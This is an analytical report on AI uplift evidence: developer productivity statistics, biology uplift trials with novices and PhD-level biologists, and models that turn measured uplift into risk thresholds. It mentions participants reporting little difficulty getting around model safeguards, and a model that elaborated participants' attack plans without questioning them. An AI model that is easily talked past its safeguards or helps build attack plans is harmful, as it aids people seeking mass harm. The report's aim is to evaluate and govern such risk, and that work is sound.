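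METR's intervals imply a standard error of about 6% for the average effect across all developers. If the tasks divided evenly, the standard error for the difference between the two kinds of task would be roughly twice that. The study could then have reliably detected a saving of about 31% on one kind against 5% on the other. A gap between 12% and 5% could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence for or against the idea that developers know which tasks AI will speed up.

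TFD also fitted a hierarchical model in which each developer had their own effect. The average saving was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. Each developer contributed only about 14 tasks, so an estimate from one person's tasks alone would be uncertain by a factor of about two either way. The model must therefore have pulled the estimates strongly towards the average. This makes 25% more believable than the largest raw estimate would be, but some developers may have gained considerably more.

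None of these methods can recover the effect on tasks that developers kept out of the trial. TFD calculates a saving of 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and AI helped the missing ones about as much as it helped the most responsive ones in the data. TFD presents this figure as a rough exploration, not a best guess.

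## Judging the uplift trials in biology

Two studies of AI uplift in biology, which used similar models from mid-2025, seem to contradict each other. Novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet at answering hard questions on a computer, but the two groups hardly differed at laboratory work. Depending on which study it read, a safety team could conclude that AI gives novices much of an expert's ability or almost none of it.

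### From written plans to the laboratory bench

The first trials tested only written plans. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which small teams played attackers. Some teams had just the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable the teams' plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With about a dozen teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

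OpenAI ran a bigger study the same year, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. The accuracy of written answers was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may not be due to their expertise.

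In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had novices write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that plans written with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* points out that uplift studies like this one had only 8 to 10 participants. The scores may also partly reflect how well the model writes.

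*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US that tested uplift in hands-on laboratory work instead of on paper. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a short, harmless experiment with either an AI model or only the internet. Hong and colleagues place the pilot among a few earlier hands-on studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. Researchers can use studies of that size to learn how to run a larger trial, but not to measure uplift with useful precision.

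### Eight weeks of laboratory work

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the larger trial with Luca Righetti of METR in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Earlier that year, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to METR (2026), nobody knew whether a novice could use that kind of knowledge to do laboratory work.

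Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then 39 four-hour sessions, about as much time as a month of full-time work. Staff taught them safety but no technique, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

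The internet group probably made little use of AI. The researchers blocked its access to AI tools, including AI answers in search results, and only 4 of its 76 members later reported using AI occasionally.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles the main steps of making a virus. The main outcome was completing all three.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
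|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change a result like that. It also suggests that single tasks give a clearer picture because their success rates are closer to 50%. That is true of growing cells and some early steps, but fewer than one in five participants succeeded at any of the last three tasks in the table.

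The cell-growing task gave the most support for uplift. The AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, with an interval from 2 points lower to 28 points higher. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gain was 17 points and statistically significant, but that comparison is less reliable because AI may have affected who kept attending.

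The researchers pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the multiplier is above 1. This estimate is the most useful number from the trial if the tasks are similar enough to pool. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to one task. Gains at successive tasks multiply, so the limit does not rule out a larger effect on a whole project.

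The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through much of the list. Some of the early steps record only that a person started a task or asked for materials, correctly or not, and a chatbot makes asking easy. A model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. AI probably helped people start sooner and took some of them further, but it is much less clear that it would have helped more of them finish.

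### What forecasters had expected

Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had assumed a wider gap, 19% versus 40%, when they chose the size of the trial.

The forecast for the internet group wasn't clearly wrong, since 5 successes in 76 are consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. The forecast for the AI group was much too high, because 4 successes in 77 make a true rate above about 13% unlikely. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, which rules out the 15-point gain forecasters expected.

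But the forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the interval for the risk ratio reaches 2.62. So the results rule out the forecast gain in percentage points, but not quite the forecast ratio. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because success was so rare.

### Answering questions on a computer

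*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers 57 people and eight sets of problems. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered short questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

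The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were roughly 3.5 times as likely to be right. On a test of practical virology, people with AI scored 28% and people without it scored 5%.

Experts without AI had scored 22% on the same virology test, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot can replace an expert. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Experts are also useful for noticing which questions to ask, but the tests supplied the questions.

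The best model alone usually did better still. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to check its answers, so laziness alone does not explain the gap. Checking helps only people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and participants who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

The study's ten participants are too few to represent novices in general, however many questions each answers. They alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one. Most were staff on hourly pay with no reward for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no AI. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Even so, the gain was large and appeared on seven of the eight problem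 sets, so these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

The abstract also states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting around the models' safeguards. But that figure is the share whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty. People often leave out things nobody asked about, so this is weaker evidence that the safeguards failed than direct reports of little difficulty would be.

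### Why the two results differ

The choice of measure explains some of the gap, because an odds ratio of about 4 sounds larger than a risk ratio of 1.4. But a gap remains when both results are odds ratios. For growing cells, where AI seemed to help most in the laboratory, the odds ratio was about 1.8 (interval 0.9 to 3.5), less than half of 4.16.

The models don't explain the difference either, since both groups of participants could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

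A more important difference is how well people did without AI. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of the computer questions right, which left a lot of room for AI to help. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells. They had weeks to practise and could watch other people do it, and both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In one of the computer tasks, a long virology problem, researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it (53% against 58%). If the models' main contribution was finding and explaining published knowledge, giving everyone that knowledge would remove most of the uplift. But a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task, so its result can't be attributed to the shared paper alone.

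Copying a model's answer also works much better on a quiz than in the laboratory. Submitting the answer completes the quiz question, but a person in the laboratory still has to interpret the instructions, carry them out and recognise when something has gone wrong, perhaps several days later. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or think of a good follow-up question. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

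The laboratory participants may also have used AI poorly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can comment on photographs of an experiment. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells. This doesn't rule out a benefit from better use, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions.

The results only partly fit the popular explanation that biology requires tacit knowledge (know-how that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down). Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique and judgement by eye, yet novices did better at it than at any other core task, with or without AI. They did much worse at assembling DNA, which begins with work that people can do entirely on a computer. A model should have been most useful there, but the AI group did no better than the internet group.

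### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published an analysis of the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that both inexperience and wrong advice from the models held people back.

Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the choices that people make on a computer before assembling DNA. According to the original trial, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, some right and some wrong, so the researchers checked the notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

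| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

By the original count, 56 people had made the right choices, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. By the new count, only 29 had made the right choices, so the success rate was 41%. Novices therefore look about twice as good at the hands-on work as before, and earlier mistakes appear to explain more of the failures.

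The recount convincingly corrects the record, but 41% probably overstates how often novices in general would succeed with good advice. The 29 people selected themselves by getting the earlier choices right. They were probably more able or careful than the rest, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway and describe 41% as an upper bound.

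Looking at the last attempt may also exaggerate the role of advice. Suppose someone makes the right choice, fails because of poor technique, and then tries something else. The recount would classify that failure as a wrong choice, even though the original problem was technique.

By a rough calculation, better advice could have produced a substantial gain on this task or none at all. The recount found 31 people who had used the wrong materials or an unsuitable method. If correct advice had let 41% of them succeed, about 13 more people would have completed the task, raising the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. If the 31 were less skilled at the bench than the 29 and succeeded half as often, the rate would have been 24%. If all 31 would have failed anyway, it would have stayed at 16%.

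The recount also covers only the AI group, so researchers would have to read the internet group's notebooks in the same way to learn whether the models led people to worse choices than the internet did. They should still compare everyone who started, because AI may change who gets as far as the right choices. The only randomized comparison for this task is 12 of 77 against 14 of 76.

Hong and colleagues had already reported independent evidence for the claim about bad advice. The models often gave wrong answers at this stage, and the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to get the right ones. So I think wrong advice was likely one reason for the lack of uplift, though we don't know how much it contributed.

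Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but asking a new model the old questions tests only its advice. A trial could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some novices the correct choices at the start and leaving others to work them out with AI. Comparing how many in each group finished would show how much wrong advice had reduced completion.

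Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in days or weeks but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Their evidence is mostly their own experience and the large number of students who learn such techniques. The results for growing cells support their claim about basic techniques. But about 94% of the novices did not complete the core sequence in 156 hours, so quickly learned techniques were not enough for most of them in that time.

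### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic's more recent trials involve people with much more training. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the biology evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons. Anthropic's assessments therefore focus on whether a model can replace or speed up experts. The company regards rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

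Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make it fail.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
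|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, but the control group had six people, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be the worse model, so chance or different conditions can probably shift a group's average by about one failure. For example, the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

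None of the 12 people produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. With so few people, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%. The model alone did about as well as biologists using it, which suggests that even trained people added little to its work on this task.

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that readers of safety evaluations should ask what researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. This trial measured the quality of written instructions. Anthropic itself warns that even a perfect score would leave a large gap between having a written procedure and carrying it out.

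In a second exercise, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to develop a plan for a catastrophic attack. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The exercise as described had no group working without the model, so the experts relied on their own opinions to judge how much it had improved the plans.

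Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists felt the model helped most in areas they knew least about. One warned that people may miss mistakes outside their own field, which is a good reason not to treat such ratings as measurements of uplift.

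### Expert teams and estimates of time saved

The exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, used teams of experts and two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

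If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is 120 hours, and fitting that into 16 hours would be a speed-up of 7.5 times, compared with about 4 times for Opus 5.5. But these figures come from people's estimates for work that nobody did. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even though they had worked both with and without it.

Reproducing a report is also a different task from solving the problem in it. Models write long reports with many citations, so reproducing everything in one could take weeks even if an unaided team could reach an equally good plan in days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of the time saved was on plans that graders did not expect to work. The card also describes persistent failures of judgement, such as overestimating how original a small variation was.

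The estimate of time saved nearly doubled between the two models, but Mowshowitz calls the overall results a modest improvement. Either the new model saves a lot of time without improving the plans much, or the estimates are unreliable, and the exercise cannot show which. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had likewise reported only modest differences between that model and Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations.

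A better design, like METR's pilot with two Claude models, would randomly give some teams the older model and others the newer one. Graders would score the reports without knowing which model each team used, so the comparison would no longer depend on anyone's guess about working without AI.

### What nobody has tested

Trained researchers have used AI systems in real laboratory projects. Hong and colleagues cite several successful demonstrations, but demonstrations have no comparison group. As of early December 2026, no published randomized trial appears to have compared experts doing practical biology with and without AI, and no large trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with models from 2026. In April Anthropic said it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill, which may fill part of this gap.

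A trial with experts can be a manageable size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 SD, researchers would need about 200 experts if half worked with AI and half without. If each expert did one task with AI and a similar one without, in random order, about 30 could be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between an expert's results on the two tasks. The tasks would have to be hard, or scored by the time taken, because experts already succeed at routine ones.

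The last three rows of the table are combinations for which there is no trial.

| Participants' skill | Study | Comparison | Outcome | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams | RAND, 2024 | Internet | Written attack plans | Seven weeks | No significant difference |
| Students | OpenAI, 2024 | Internet | Written answers | Hours | +0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Biologists with PhDs | OpenAI, 2024 | Internet | Written answers | Hours | +0.88 points out of 10, not significant |
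| Novices | Anthropic, 2025 | Internet | Written acquisition plans | Up to two days | Scores about 2.5 times as high |
| Novices | Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | Internet | Practical laboratory work | Short pilot | Too small for a useful estimate |
| Novices | Hong and colleagues | Internet | Practical laboratory work | Eight weeks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Novices | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Internet | Computer-based problems | Up to 13 hours a task | About 17% against 5% correct |
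| PhD-level biologists | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Internet or an older model | Written procedure | 16 hours | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| PhD-level biologists | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | None | Written attack plans | Up to 16 hours | No plan both greatly improved and likely to work |
| Expert teams | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz | Graders' estimates | Written reports | 16 hours | An estimated 15 working days of work |
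| Novices with 2026 models | No large trial | | Practical laboratory work | | |
| People with some laboratory training | No trial | | Practical laboratory work | | |
| Experts | No trial | | Practical laboratory work | | |

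## Turning measured effects into a risk threshold

The biology trials measured uplift in completed tasks, correct answers and critical failures, not harm itself. To decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, a developer has to estimate how much extra harm access to the model would cause. That depends on the uplift, how many people would try to misuse the model, and how much damage each success would do.

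For a group of people with similar skill, the added expected harm in a year is:

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who try, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and H is the average harm from one success. Adding up the groups gives the total. An uplift trial can estimate only p₁ − p₀, so N and H have to come from other sources.

The formula uses the risk difference instead of the risk ratio. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) show why in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by pointing out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

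### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, for an unnamed harmful task.

| Group | People who try each year | Chance of success, without and with the model | Risk ratio | Added expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% to 0.05% | 5 | 0.4 |
| People with some training | 100 | 0.5% to 1% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Experts | 10 | 10% to 13% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,110 | | | 1.2 |

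An expected 0.4 successes a year means about two every five years. Novices have the largest risk ratio and experts the largest rise in percentage points, but people with some training add the most successes.

That ranking is fragile. If one success counts as one unit of harm, modest changes to the head counts or the severity put a different group first:

| Change to the example | Novices | Some training | Experts |
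|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3,000 novices try | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 30 experts try | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| An expert's success does 10 times the harm | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

### A separate limit for each group

Estimates of harm based on a single average effect can be badly wrong. A trial that recruited equal numbers from the three groups would find an average gain of 1.18 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1,110 people gives 13 added successes, about 11 times the true figure. A trial of novices alone would find a gain of 0.04 points, which gives 0.44 added successes, a little over a third of the true figure.

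A single ratio also fails as a threshold. A rule that required safeguards whenever a model doubled a group's chance of success would not cover the experts, even if their successes did the most harm. It would also require safeguards for changes that hardly matter, such as a fivefold rise from one in a million, which would add only 0.004 successes among 1,000 novices.

A regulator could instead decide how much added harm to tolerate in total, give each group a share, and work backwards:

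largest tolerable rise in success = group's share ÷ (N × H)

Suppose the regulator tolerates 0.6 added successes a year, split evenly, and all successes do equal harm. The last column shows how large a trial would need to be to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size on an easier version of the task, which half of people complete unaided. We assume the odds ratio is the same for both versions.

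| Group | Largest tolerable rise | As an odds ratio | People needed with the model, and again without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.01% to 0.03% | 3.0 | 55 |
| Some training | 0.5% to 0.7% | 1.4 | 550 |
| Experts | 10% to 12% | 1.2 | 1,500 |

The experts' limit is the hardest to check, and experts are also the hardest people to recruit.

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and a capability threshold as a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because researchers can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate harm. They think estimates of harm should inform decisions but not determine them.

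A regulator cannot use a formula to decide how much harm to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues report that for an accident killing 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the level, since the public bears the harm.

### When the estimate is uncertain

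Suppose each success at the harmful task does $100 million of damage. A safeguard would prevent 80% of the added successes but cost legitimate users $50 million a year in lost benefits. The evidence leaves three possibilities:

| Case | Probability | Added successes without the safeguard | Loss without the safeguard | Loss with it, including its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0.3 | $30 million | $56 million |
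| Central | 40% | 1.2 | $120 million | $74 million |
| High | 10% | 6 | $600 million | $170 million |
| Average | | 1.23 | $123 million | $75 million |

In the low case, which is the most likely, the safeguard costs more than it saves. On average across the cases, though, it saves $48 million a year. The high case has only a 10% chance of being true but accounts for almost half of the expected harm. A developer that planned for the most likely case would therefore make the wrong choice, even if it cared only about averages.

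The reason to look at the upper end is stronger when harm is irreversible, because a developer can remove a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary but cannot bring back people who died or recall weights that others have downloaded. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more severe and less reversible harms. The Dutch nuclear industry has a rule of this kind, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

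*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for biology. Safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of simulated uplift exceeded a limit fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. With that limit, a 10% probability that the model more than doubles the chance of success would be enough to require safeguards.

Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the right kind of estimate depends on its use. Setting a threshold may require an upper bound, but a lower bound or a rough sense of direction may be enough to decide which safeguard to build first. They also warn that most risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so the models' totals may be closer to lower bounds.

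Under a rule based only on the upper end of the interval, almost any model could fail after a small trial, because small trials have wide intervals. That gives developers a good reason to run larger trials, but for very rare outcomes even a large trial leaves the upper end high. The decision therefore also has to account for the downsides of safeguards.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

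The uplift that helps an attacker plan an experiment also helps students and medical researchers. The $50 million in the example could come about if 2 million people used the model for biology, each gained $500 a year from it, and the safeguard removed 5% of that value by refusing harmless requests. The safeguard prevents about $98 million of expected harm, so it would be worth having as long as it removed less than about 9.8% of the value. A cruder filter that removed half the value would cost $500 million, which is more than the harm it prevented.

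Developers can preserve more of the benefit by restricting some users more than others. For example, they could refuse sensitive requests from the public but answer them for biologists whose identity and employer they have checked. This would keep most of the benefit but also the risk from experts and trained people who pass the check. In the worked example, blocking novices completely would remove a third of the added successes, but only about a tenth of the added harm if an expert's success did ten times as much harm as a novice's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that insiders can get around verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective against them.

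Many industries handle the trade-off with two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, a company must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could do the same, though benefits are hard to value. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

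### Do novices or experts matter more?

The best argument for concentrating on novices is that there are so many of them. A country of 300 million people might have 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If the wish to cause mass harm is equally rare among biologists and everyone else, there are about 1,500 willing novices for every willing biologist. In the worked example, an expert's chance of success rises 75 times as much as a novice's, which would be far too little to offset the difference in numbers.

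This argument has some historical support. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mainly to the difficulty of the technology. If AI made the technology easy to use, many people who now have the motive but not the means could become dangerous. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed, and his work was in chemistry, not biology. In the eight-week laboratory trial, about 94% of novices did not finish the core tasks, with or without AI.

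The first argument for focusing on experts is that the task is long. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled an attack as a chain of steps, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. They found that a biological attack would likely come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

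A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for each expert, novices pass each step 20% of the time, and experts pass 90% of the time. The ratio of successful novices to successful experts is:

1,000 × (0.2 ÷ 0.9)ᵏ

where k is the number of steps. With six steps, an expert is about eight times as likely as a novice to be behind a success. With three steps, a novice is about 11 times as likely. An AI system that made half of the steps unnecessary would therefore change who poses the greater threat.

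Experts may also be more willing to attack, and more dangerous when they do, than the head-count argument assumes. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in science. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a small gain could matter more when they have specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. Experts can probably also use a model's help sooner, so developers who wait for novices to succeed in trials may act long after the model has become useful to experts.

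almauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes a similar complaint from Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson. They think the field pays too much attention to a lone terrorist with a virus and too little to states and organised groups.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing who is likely to carry out an attack with who would carry out the extra attacks that the model makes possible. In the worked example, experts account for 1.0 of the 1.6 successes expected without AI, but only 0.3 of the 1.2 that AI adds. People who say experts are the main danger and people who say AI mainly helps the less skilled could therefore both be right about the same task.

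The answer also depends on the kind of harm. Where attacks are short, cheap and common, as in online fraud, novices probably account for more of the added harm. For biological attacks that still require many difficult steps, people with training seem the greater concern for now. The case for focusing on novices will get stronger if AI and laboratory automation remove some of those steps. People with intermediate skill get little attention in this dispute, although they added the most successes in the example.

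### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula holds the number of people who try constant, but access to AI may change it. If the model persuaded 3,000 novices to try instead of 1,000, they would add 1.4 expected successes instead of 0.4 (3,000 × 0.05% − 1,000 × 0.01%). A trial cannot detect this because the researchers give every participant the task. Anterola and colleagues therefore use a fuller version that lets all three terms change:

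added harm = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀)

The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without AI. Events unrelated to a model's abilities can also change these terms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempts, success and severity, and concludes that more non-great-power conflicts would probably increase that harm.

Police, laboratory suppliers and other defences can stop people whom a trial would count as successful. If they stop 90% of would-be successes in the worked example, whether or not the attacker has AI, the successes added by AI fall from 1.2 to 0.12. But if AI also helps attackers avoid detection, so that defences stop only 80% of would-be successes among those who use it, the figure rises to 0.40. A trial that leaves out detection could overstate the harm while missing one of the ways AI increases it.

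Scarce materials can also limit success, but less than it seems when there are several ways to get them. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, a person who tries all three has a 27% chance of getting the materials. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as a single obstacle understates the risk.

Safeguards on the model also change how much effort an attack takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates annual harm from the number of attempts, the time attackers are willing to spend and the damage from each success. It compares the result with and without the AI assistant. If getting around the safeguards usually takes more time than the assistant would save, most attackers gain nothing from using the assistant.

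### Risk models with real estimates

Researchers have gone furthest with this approach for cyberattacks, where there are records of past losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They followed the method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025):

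1. Estimate four factors without AI: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from each success.
2. Choose benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI system is.
3. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score.
4. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, and multiply the factors each time to get a range for total harm.

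The AI systems of late 2025 raised estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional rise, but the increases did not consistently favour either low-skill or high-skill attackers. The decreases in the other two scenarios are hard to interpret. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, and language models playing experts estimated the rest. These simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which could lower the average even if AI did not make attackers less effective.

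Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. One reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1, while a head count has no upper limit. Uplift trials can reduce the uncertainty about success but not about the number of attackers. The human estimates also had a long upper tail, with the average harm higher than three quarters of the simulated values. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

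Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. About 73% of that came from the two least skilled of five tiers of attackers, who carry out large numbers of cheap attacks. The researchers acknowledge that this share partly reflects how they chose to divide existing harm between the tiers, so it is weaker support for concentrating on novices than it may seem.

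The same researchers declined to give a number for biology. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of how many people try, how often they succeed or how many people would die. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events to convert test results into risk estimates. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but choosing the cases and comparisons also requires judgement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are common in this field partly because it lacks reliable risk estimates.

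### Are the inputs just guesses?

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that these models add much. The commenter argues that modelling adds more in nuclear safety. For AI, if experts have already guessed each attacker's chance of success, the commenter sees little to learn from multiplying it by guesses about the number of attackers and attacks. The commenter still wants experts to explain their reasoning, because that makes it easier to check.

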